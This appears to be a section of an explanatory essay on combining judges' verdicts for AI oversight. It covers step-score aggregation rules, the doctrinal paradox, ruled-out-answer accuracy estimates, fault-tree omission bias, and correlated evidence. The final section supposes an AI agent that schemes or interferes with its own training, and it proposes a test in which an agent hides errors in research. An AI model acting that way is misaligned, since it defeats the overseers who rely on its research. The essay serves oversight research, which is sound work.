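Judges often return scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. A weighted average suits a checklist on which a strength in one item can make up for a weakness in another. It is a poor rule for an argument, because if nineteen steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.05, the average is 0.94 even though the argument almost certainly fails. The official could therefore treat a few questions, such as safety, as conditions that the report must meet, and average only the rest.

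Research on AI reasoning has compared the alternatives in detail. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, and developers use it to choose among several solutions to the same problem. Suppose that solution A has ten steps that each score 0.95, while solution B has three steps that score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70:

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 | 0.69 |
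| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Lowest score | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The product ranks B first, largely because B is shorter, and every other rule ranks A first. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) measures this effect by deleting steps from solutions and rescoring them, and finds that the choice changes more often under the product than under the geometric mean.

No single rule for combining verdicts has worked best in every study. The geometric mean did best or nearly best in *Grounding the Score* (2026). In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the ordinary mean did slightly better than the lowest score, but the researchers kept the lowest score because one error invalidates a proof. In *SCAN* (2025), a vote among the solutions' answers, weighted by each solution's lowest score, worked better than picking the solution whose lowest score was highest.

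Part of the disagreement comes from what the scores mean. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the product or the lowest score works well when each score is the probability that a step is correct. Some models instead learn to predict whether a solution will eventually reach the right answer. Their last score already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying the scores would count the same doubt several times. The official should find out what a judge's scores mean before combining them.

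These experiments reward picking the best of several solutions, but even the best one may be wrong. To accept or reject a single report, the official also needs a threshold, and a threshold for the product would have to change with the number of steps. Ought's best setting for film reviews relied on the weakest step and had a similar problem with the number of judges.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

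Voting on several connected questions can produce a set of answers that no sensible person would hold. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain this with a court that must find a defendant liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it:

| Judge | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
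| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the premises and derives the conclusion, but not if it votes directly on the conclusion.

The conflict can arise even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though each condition has majority support.

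List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent opinions the judges may hold, treats the judges alike, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. Deriving the conclusion from the premises avoids this result by dropping the last condition, since it ignores the judges' votes on the conclusion.

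Decomposing an argument usually settles, without anyone noticing, whether judges vote on the premises or on the conclusion. If each judge sees only one premise, no judge can vote on the conclusion. This can be an advantage for long arguments. Suppose three judges are each right about 90% of premises, independently, and a sound argument has twenty premises. A majority is right about each premise 97.2% of the time, so voting on each premise accepts the argument 57% of the time (0.972²⁰). If each judge instead assesses all twenty premises alone and then votes on the conclusion, each accepts the argument only 12% of the time, and a majority accepts it 4% of the time.

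With two premises, the figures are 94% and 91%, and voting on premises also accepts slightly more false conclusions (2.7% against 2.3% when one premise is false). The calculation assumes that the premises settle the conclusion. The official could test this by giving a few judges the whole report and asking for a direct verdict. If they mostly reject a recommendation whose premises all passed, either these judges are misjudging a premise or the list of premises is incomplete.

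### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes nobody can judge the conclusion because judging it takes knowledge from several fields. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such answers.

The system chooses among *K* possible answers, and one specialist is responsible for each. For every question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks them only whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer, chosen with equal probability from all the wrong answers.

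Consider the questions with a "no". Let *A* be the system's accuracy and *q* the share of questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out answer. When the system is right, it always avoids it. When the system is wrong, it has chosen one of *K* − 1 wrong answers, so it avoids the ruled-out one with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). Therefore

*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1),

and solving for *A* gives

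*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

If there are four possible answers and the system avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Ruling out one answer says less than giving the right one, so the method needs more labels. To match the precision of *n* correct answers, it takes

(1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) × *n*

ruled-out ones. In the example, that is about 3.9 times as many. With sixteen possible answers and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71 times as many.

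Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on questions with known answers. On a medical exam, 300 ruled-out answers gave an estimated accuracy of 92.7%, with nearly twice the uncertainty of the 92.9% estimate from 300 correct answers. On sorting Japanese financial reports into sixteen industries, ruled-out answers gave 10.8%, with an uncertainty of about 16 points, while correct answers gave 19.4%. Combining both kinds of answer, with more weight on whichever was more precise, gave steadier results. The estimates were also good enough to guide an automated search for better AI agents.

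No specialists took part in these tests; a program produced the ruled-out answers from the known correct ones, so every "no" was right. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula multiplies any error in *q* by *K* − 1. Yin and colleagues suggest that existing methods for noisy or biased labels could help.

The method also measures average accuracy over many questions, while the official has one report. A chemist, an accountant and a pipe engineer could each find nothing wrong in their own field and still miss a fault that spans fields, like the one about the old pipes.

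### Causes missing from the list

All these rules combine verdicts on the listed pieces, and people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave students a *fault tree* (a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches) showing why a car might not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the results.

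One group saw six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw only three of the six named branches, plus "all other problems". The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

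If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the share of the deleted branches to "all other problems". They moved only a small part of it:

| Group | Deleted branches | Expected share for "other" | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

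The mechanics, who averaged about fifteen years' experience, did little better. A second study found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

The expected shares come from the people who saw the full tree, and naming a branch may have led them to overestimate it. The groups were also small, with between 13 and 29 people in all but one. So the experiment shows that the layout of a list changes people's estimates, but not which estimates were closest to the truth. That is enough to worry the official, because if the assistant divides the risks of the new treatment into chemistry, cost and staffing, four careful judges could approve every branch without anyone thinking of the pipes. A line for "other"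 is not enough, so it would help if someone listed the possible problems before seeing the assistant's list.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

The rules so far also require a clear verdict on each piece, which judges can't always give. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some pieces of a safety assessment remain matters of judgment, and that misjudging one experiment's relevance could invalidate any assessment that relies on it. Even sound answers are hard to combine, because each is a probability and their uncertainties are connected. Debate, by contrast, was designed for deductive arguments, whose pieces combine by logic.

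In their example, an AI research agent writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Treated as independent evidence, the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they can all be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an agent is initially equally likely to be safe or scheming. If the theory is right, a paper comes out favorable 90% of the time for a safe agent and 30% of the time for a scheming one. Ten favorable papers are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely for a safe agent, so the probability of scheming falls to about 0.002%.

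Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that in this case papers come out favorable 90% of the time for either kind of agent. Ten favorable papers have a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, for a safe agent. For a scheming agent, the probability is

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035.

The papers are only ten times as likely given a safe agent as given a scheming one, so the probability of scheming is about 9%, thousands of times higher than before. The uncertainty stated in each paper may be accurate, assuming the theory is correct.

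Bowkis and colleagues trace such connections to the weights and training data that AI agents share, the biases that human reviewers share, and the methods and concepts that research projects share. Some connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others don't show up when papers are compared two at a time. For example, the results of two coin tosses and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent, but together those two determine the third. Connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

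They suggest borrowing from fields that already combine connected judgments, such as forecasting and safety engineering. A *Bayesian belief network*, for instance, is a diagram that shows which findings depend on which assumptions, with probabilities attached. They also propose two tests. One checks whether AI agents can predict sets of connected events. In the other, one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and a second team looks for them. Compactification, described earlier, would leave fewer connections to track. These are plans for research, and a belief network, like the fault tree, can include only what somebody thought of.

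Once someone has identified a shared assumption, though, they know what to study next. In the example above, ten more favorable papers based on the same theory would leave the probability of scheming at about 9%, while evidence that raised confidence in the theory from 90% to 99% would lower that probability to about 1%. Likewise, if the official's five safety studies all used one laboratory's measurements, checking that laboratory would be more useful than a sixth study that relied on it.
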